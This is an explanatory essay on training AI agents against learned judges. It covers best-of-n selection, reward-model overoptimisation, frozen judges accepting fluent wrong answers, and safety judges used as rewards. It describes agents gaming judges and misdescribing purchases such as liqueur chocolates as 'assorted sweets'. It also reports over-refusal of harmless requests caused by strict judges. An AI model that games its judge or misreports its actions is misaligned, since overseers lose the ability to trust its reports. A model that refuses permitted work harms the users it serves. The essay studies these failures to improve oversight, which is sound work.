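A test on human labels measures how often a judge is wrong about the runs an agent produces now. That is enough if the judge is used only for monitoring. If it misses one violation in five, auditors who rely on it miss one in five too, and this stays roughly true until the agent or its tasks change. But training the agent on the judge's verdicts makes high-scoring runs more common, including those with violations the judge misses, so the old test soon describes runs the agent no longer produces.

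A judge that blocks actions falls between these cases. Suppose it catches 80% of attempts to buy alcohol, and a blocked agent tries again in a different way each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 89%.

### Picking the best of 64 runs

The simplest way to optimise against a judge is *best-of-n*. The agent does the same task n times, and a program keeps the run with the highest score. Suppose the score measures how much the customer likes the basket, minus a large penalty if the judge flags the run. In 0.1% of runs, the shopping agent buys liqueur chocolates that the judge overlooks, and customers like these baskets so much that such a run wins whenever it appears. With 64 runs, the chance of selecting a violation is

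$$1-0.999^{64}\approx0.062$$

The program therefore selects a missed violation about 6% of the time, 62 times as often as a random draw would. A test on 5,000 ordinary runs would have contained about five of these mistakes, so the judge would have looked excellent.

Best-of-n can make a rare kind of run at most n times as common, but repeated training has no such limit. If developers train the agent to imitate the selected runs, 6.2% of its new runs are missed violations. Selecting the best of 64 again raises the share to $1-0.938^{64}$, or about 98%. Real training won't match this calculation exactly, but it also favors missed violations.

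A better judge delays this. If it missed only 0.01% of runs, the share would be 0.6% after one round, 34% after two and nearly 100% after three. The calculation assumes that breaking the rule always benefits the agent. A violation that doesn't benefit the agent shouldn't spread, so the danger is greatest for rules that get in the way of the task, such as a spending limit.

### How the number of labels affects over-optimisation

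*Over-optimisation* is the point at which further training raises the judge's score but makes the true result worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for reward models that score chatbot responses. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

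For best-of-n, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the responses away from the original model's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when n is about 150 and falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried.

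More labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels helped substantially, but training four times on the same labels made no difference. The threshold of 2,000 probably doesn't apply to judges built on current language models, which can apply much of a rule before they are trained as judges. Wen and colleagues' judge, for example, started at 69% accuracy.

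*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It found one formula that fit well across model sizes, noise levels and optimisation methods. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest set covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more labels from the benefit of more varied prompts. For a judge of agents, 300 labels on near-identical runs would probably be much less useful than 300 on different tasks.

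Developers often penalise an agent for moving too far from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping training early, and didn't improve the gold score reached at a given distance from that behaviour. The penalty requires no labels, but developers need human verdicts on current runs to know when to stop.

### What happens to frozen judges

Developers train a frozen judge once and do not update it while the agent learns. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school maths problems against frozen judges. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a model with half a billion parameters, which initially answered 33% of the problems correctly. The middle columns give the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted.

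| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The model trained against the weakest judge learned to write solutions that the judge almost always accepted, even though nearly all of them were wrong. The share of correct answers fell to 9%. When Wang trained the same model on the true answers instead, it ended at 32%, so the judge caused the fall. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were often fluent. One solution went through each step of an addition problem correctly, then gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

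Across 12 pairings of judge and model, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be fooled less. But a judge's initial error rate was a poor predictor of its final one. Three judges that accepted 27% or 28% of wrong answers before training accepted between 76% and 89% afterwards.

Even without training, an optimiser can find a judge's weaknesses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program optimised an agent by rewriting its prompt and keeping the versions a judge preferred. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the program made the agent start every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The developers had tuned the judge on 15 code projects until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

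### A safety judge as the reward

The closest measurements for safety rules come from Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained two chatbots, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, against a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. On human-labelled responses, the judge had confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones and had never confidently flagged a harmless one. Training could therefore steer the chatbots towards the kinds of harmful response that the judge passed.

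When the reward was 1 minus the probability of harm, the share of responses to harmful prompts that were harmful but confidently passed by the judge fell from 1.48% to 0.54% in the main run. It fell in all 11 runs that used this reward, though the decrease was statistically clear in only seven. Harm that the judge detected fell even faster, so the judge missed a growing share of the harm that remained.

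The result changed when Lee and colleagues turned the same judge's output into a yes-or-no verdict, giving a response a reward of 1 if the judge's probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Harm that the judge confidently passed then rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. A standard test of harmful requests would not have revealed this increase, because the chatbot's rate of harmful answers on that test fell from 29% to about 16%.

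The difference makes sense because the probability reward can separate responses that the yes-or-no reward treats alike. If the judge gives a subtly harmful response a 0.45 probability of being harmful and a harmless one 0.02, both get the same yes-or-no reward, but their probability rewards are 0.55 and 0.98. This matters because the chatbot learns from comparisons between eight responses to the same prompt. With yes-or-no rewards, all eight scored the same in 92% of groups for harmful prompts, so the chatbot learned nothing from those groups. Using the judge's probability requires no additional labels. However, Lee and colleagues tested the yes-or-no reward on only one of the two chatbots.

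Another model, Qwen3Guard, measured harm, and people often disagreed with it. In an audit of 200 responses from the end of training, two annotators labelled as harmful only 13.3% of those that Qwen3Guard had flagged but the judge had confidently passed. Agreement between the annotators was also low (kappa 0.21). The audit can't confirm that the missed harm fell, because it didn't cover earlier training.

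The audit also showed why a second machine judge can't replace people. Ten responses that the judge had confidently passed were harmful according to the final human labels. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught one of the ten.

### Fresh labels in rounds

The most direct remedy is to label new runs as the agent changes, retrain the judge and continue training the agent. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, explains that reward models become unreliable at high scores because they were trained on the original model's outputs, which mostly score low. It describes relabelling in rounds as effective but expensive and slow.

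Labelling the same number of runs finds more of the judge's mistakes after some optimisation, because training makes runs that exploit those mistakes more common. In the liqueur chocolates example, 100 runs from the original agent have a 10% chance of containing a violation that the judge missed. After one round of selection and imitation, the chance is 99.8%. Labelling 100 runs at 20 minutes each takes about 33 hours, so three rounds take 100 hours. The agent's training has to either pause until the labels are ready or continue against an outdated judge.

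Retraining the judge and the agent in rounds reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank with each round, but that the gains levelled off after three. The most robust approach was to restart from the original model every round, although this limits how far training can improve the model. Restarting also prevents the new agent from inheriting habits that exploited an earlier judge.

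In TraCeS, Low and colleagues use much smaller rounds and retrain the violation estimator once at least 20 newly labelled runs have accumulated. They mix in older labelled runs so that retraining doesn't erase what the estimator learned from them. The computation added only about 4% to training time in the two tasks they timed, so labelling is the main burden. A rule for choosing what to relabel can reduce the labelling needed.

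### Erring towards false alarms

Developers can also make the judge stricter than the written rule, which gives an agent that satisfies it some margin for error. For the $200 rule, the judge could flag any basket above $180. This needs few labels, but it prevents the agent from spending the last $20 even when the customer wants it to.

The reward an agent loses to a judge's false alarms varies by task. In the comparison by Low and colleagues, RLSF is the method whose errors tend towards false alarms. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the agent trained with RLSF had a mean cost of only 5.8 against a limit of 25, and its reward was a third lower than that of an agent trained on the true cost (2,221 against 3,313). On Walker2d, its mean cost was even further below the limit, at 0.3, yet its reward was slightly higher than that of the agent trained on the true cost (2,798 against 2,682).

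Requiring more caution doesn't always make an agent safer. When Low and colleagues raised the share of runs that TraCeS had to make acceptable from 90% to 99%, average reward fell on all four tasks they tried, but mean cost fell on only two. On Hopper, reward dropped from 1,426 to 1,244 while cost stayed at 18.0. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, but they give no sign that the stricter target reliably improves safety.

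A judge's false alarms can train a language model to refuse harmless requests. Lee and colleagues tried sending the responses their judge was unsure about to a second model, which wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless ones in the audit. Before training, one chatbot refused 29% of requests on a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. After training with the second model added, it refused 50% and 39% in two runs, compared with 26% and 16% with the first judge alone. Its resistance to harmful requests didn't clearly improve.

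A stricter threshold reduces confident mistakes, but the second model then has to check many more responses. For Lee and colleagues, requiring 99% confidence instead of 93% would have cut confident misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of harmful responses, but it would have raised the share of all responses that the second model had to check from 19% to 63%.

### A cautious limit and a final test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents HC-RLHF, a two-step method that combines a safety margin with a statistical test.

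In the first, they train a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping an inflated estimate of its harmfulness under a limit $\tau$:

$$\hat{\mathbb E}[C]+K\,\hat{\mathbb S}[C]\le\tau$$

Here $C$ is the cost that a learned cost model assigns to a response, and $\hat{\mathbb E}$ and $\hat{\mathbb S}$ are the average and standard deviation of $C$. The factor $K$ adds a margin at least twice as wide as the one in the final test, which makes the trained chatbot more likely to pass that test.

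In the second step, the chatbot responds to $m$ prompts that they kept out of training. The cost model scores the responses, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost:

$$U=\bar C+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average score, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of a wrong pass. The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is at most $\tau$, the method returns the chatbot. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can go back to the earlier model.

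Suppose $m$ is 1,000, $s$ is 4, $\tau$ is 0 and $\delta$ is 10%, which makes the margin about 0.16. A chatbot with an average cost of −0.3 passes, because its upper bound is about −0.14. One with an average cost of −0.1 fails, because its upper bound is about 0.06, which is above $\tau$.

The method guarantees that it returns a chatbot with a true average cost above the limit at most 10% of the time. This assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts and that the average is close to normally distributed. The guarantee covers only the average. If 5% of responses were very harmful, with a cost of 10, and the rest had a cost of −1, the average would be −0.45 and the chatbot could pass.

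More importantly, "cost" means the cost model's score, and nobody checks that score against human labels during the test. The prompts are new, but the chatbot has just been trained to satisfy the same cost model. If that model misses violations involving liqueur chocolates, the test won't detect them.

Even the limit of zero has no fixed meaning, because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons. They left out the safe-or-unsafe labels that Safe-RLHF uses to set the score at which harm begins.

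In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a chatbot that exceeded the limit. With no failures in 30, the true rate could still be 9.5%, so the result only just supports the guarantee. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials never showed it stopping an unsafe one. The extra caution didn't seem to make responses less helpful. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's responses more helpful than Safe-RLHF's 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. For harmlessness, it favored HC-RLHF 46% of the time and Safe-RLHF 29%.

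Developers could run the same kind of test with human verdicts in place of the cost model's scores. As with a judge's miss rate, to show with 95% confidence that an agent breaks a rule in at most 1% of runs, they would need to label about 300 random runs and find no violations, which would take about 100 hours. Each new agent needs a new sample. If developers tested five agents that each broke the rule slightly more than 1% of the time, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one passed, so developers who test repeatedly need a stricter test.

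### Whether a frozen judge is enough

Freezing the judge before training the agent needs the fewest labels of any design, and it has worked in simulation. Dong and colleagues found that agents trained against the frozen TTCT judge broke their constraints less often than agents trained on the true cost. Hand-written functions counted the violations, so this result doesn't depend on TTCT's judgments.

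The results for TraCeS are less informative on this question. Its estimators were 89% to 97% accurate on held-out labels before the agents began learning, but the estimators kept receiving fresh labels while the agents learned. Low and colleagues tested many variations of the method, but none with a frozen estimator, so the benefit of the fresh labels is unknown.

Simulated robots also have fewer ways to mislead a judge. The judge reads positions and speeds from the simulator, and the robot can change those only by moving. A language-model agent, however, writes part of the record its judge reads. A shopping agent that describes liqueur chocolates as "assorted sweets" may get a better verdict without changing what it buys, and training would reward the description. Showing the judge the shop's product page would help, but only where such independent records exist.

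*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned classic grid-world safety tasks into text and trained agents with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a visible reward that left out a hidden safety goal. Training widened the gap between the visible reward and the hidden goal. Giving more precise credit to individual steps didn't fix this, because the reward still omitted part of the rule. The visible reward was built into the tasks and didn't come from a judge trained on human labels, so the effect may not be the same size with such a judge.

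Developers can also keep a frozen judge out of training. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses safe-or-unsafe labels to learn boundaries in a language model's internal activations. If a response starts to cross a boundary, the program shifts the activations back with as small a change as possible. The model's weights stay the same, so it never learns to exploit the boundaries, although attackers can still search for gaps. The method reduced the success of nine kinds of attack on three chatbots and preserved their general knowledge, but the tests didn't include long agent runs.

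None of these experiments uses language-model agents under written constraints to compare a frozen judge with one regularly updated on new labels, using the same total number of human labels for each. An informative comparison would need people to label random runs from the final agents, because the judge's own scores would probably look good in both cases.
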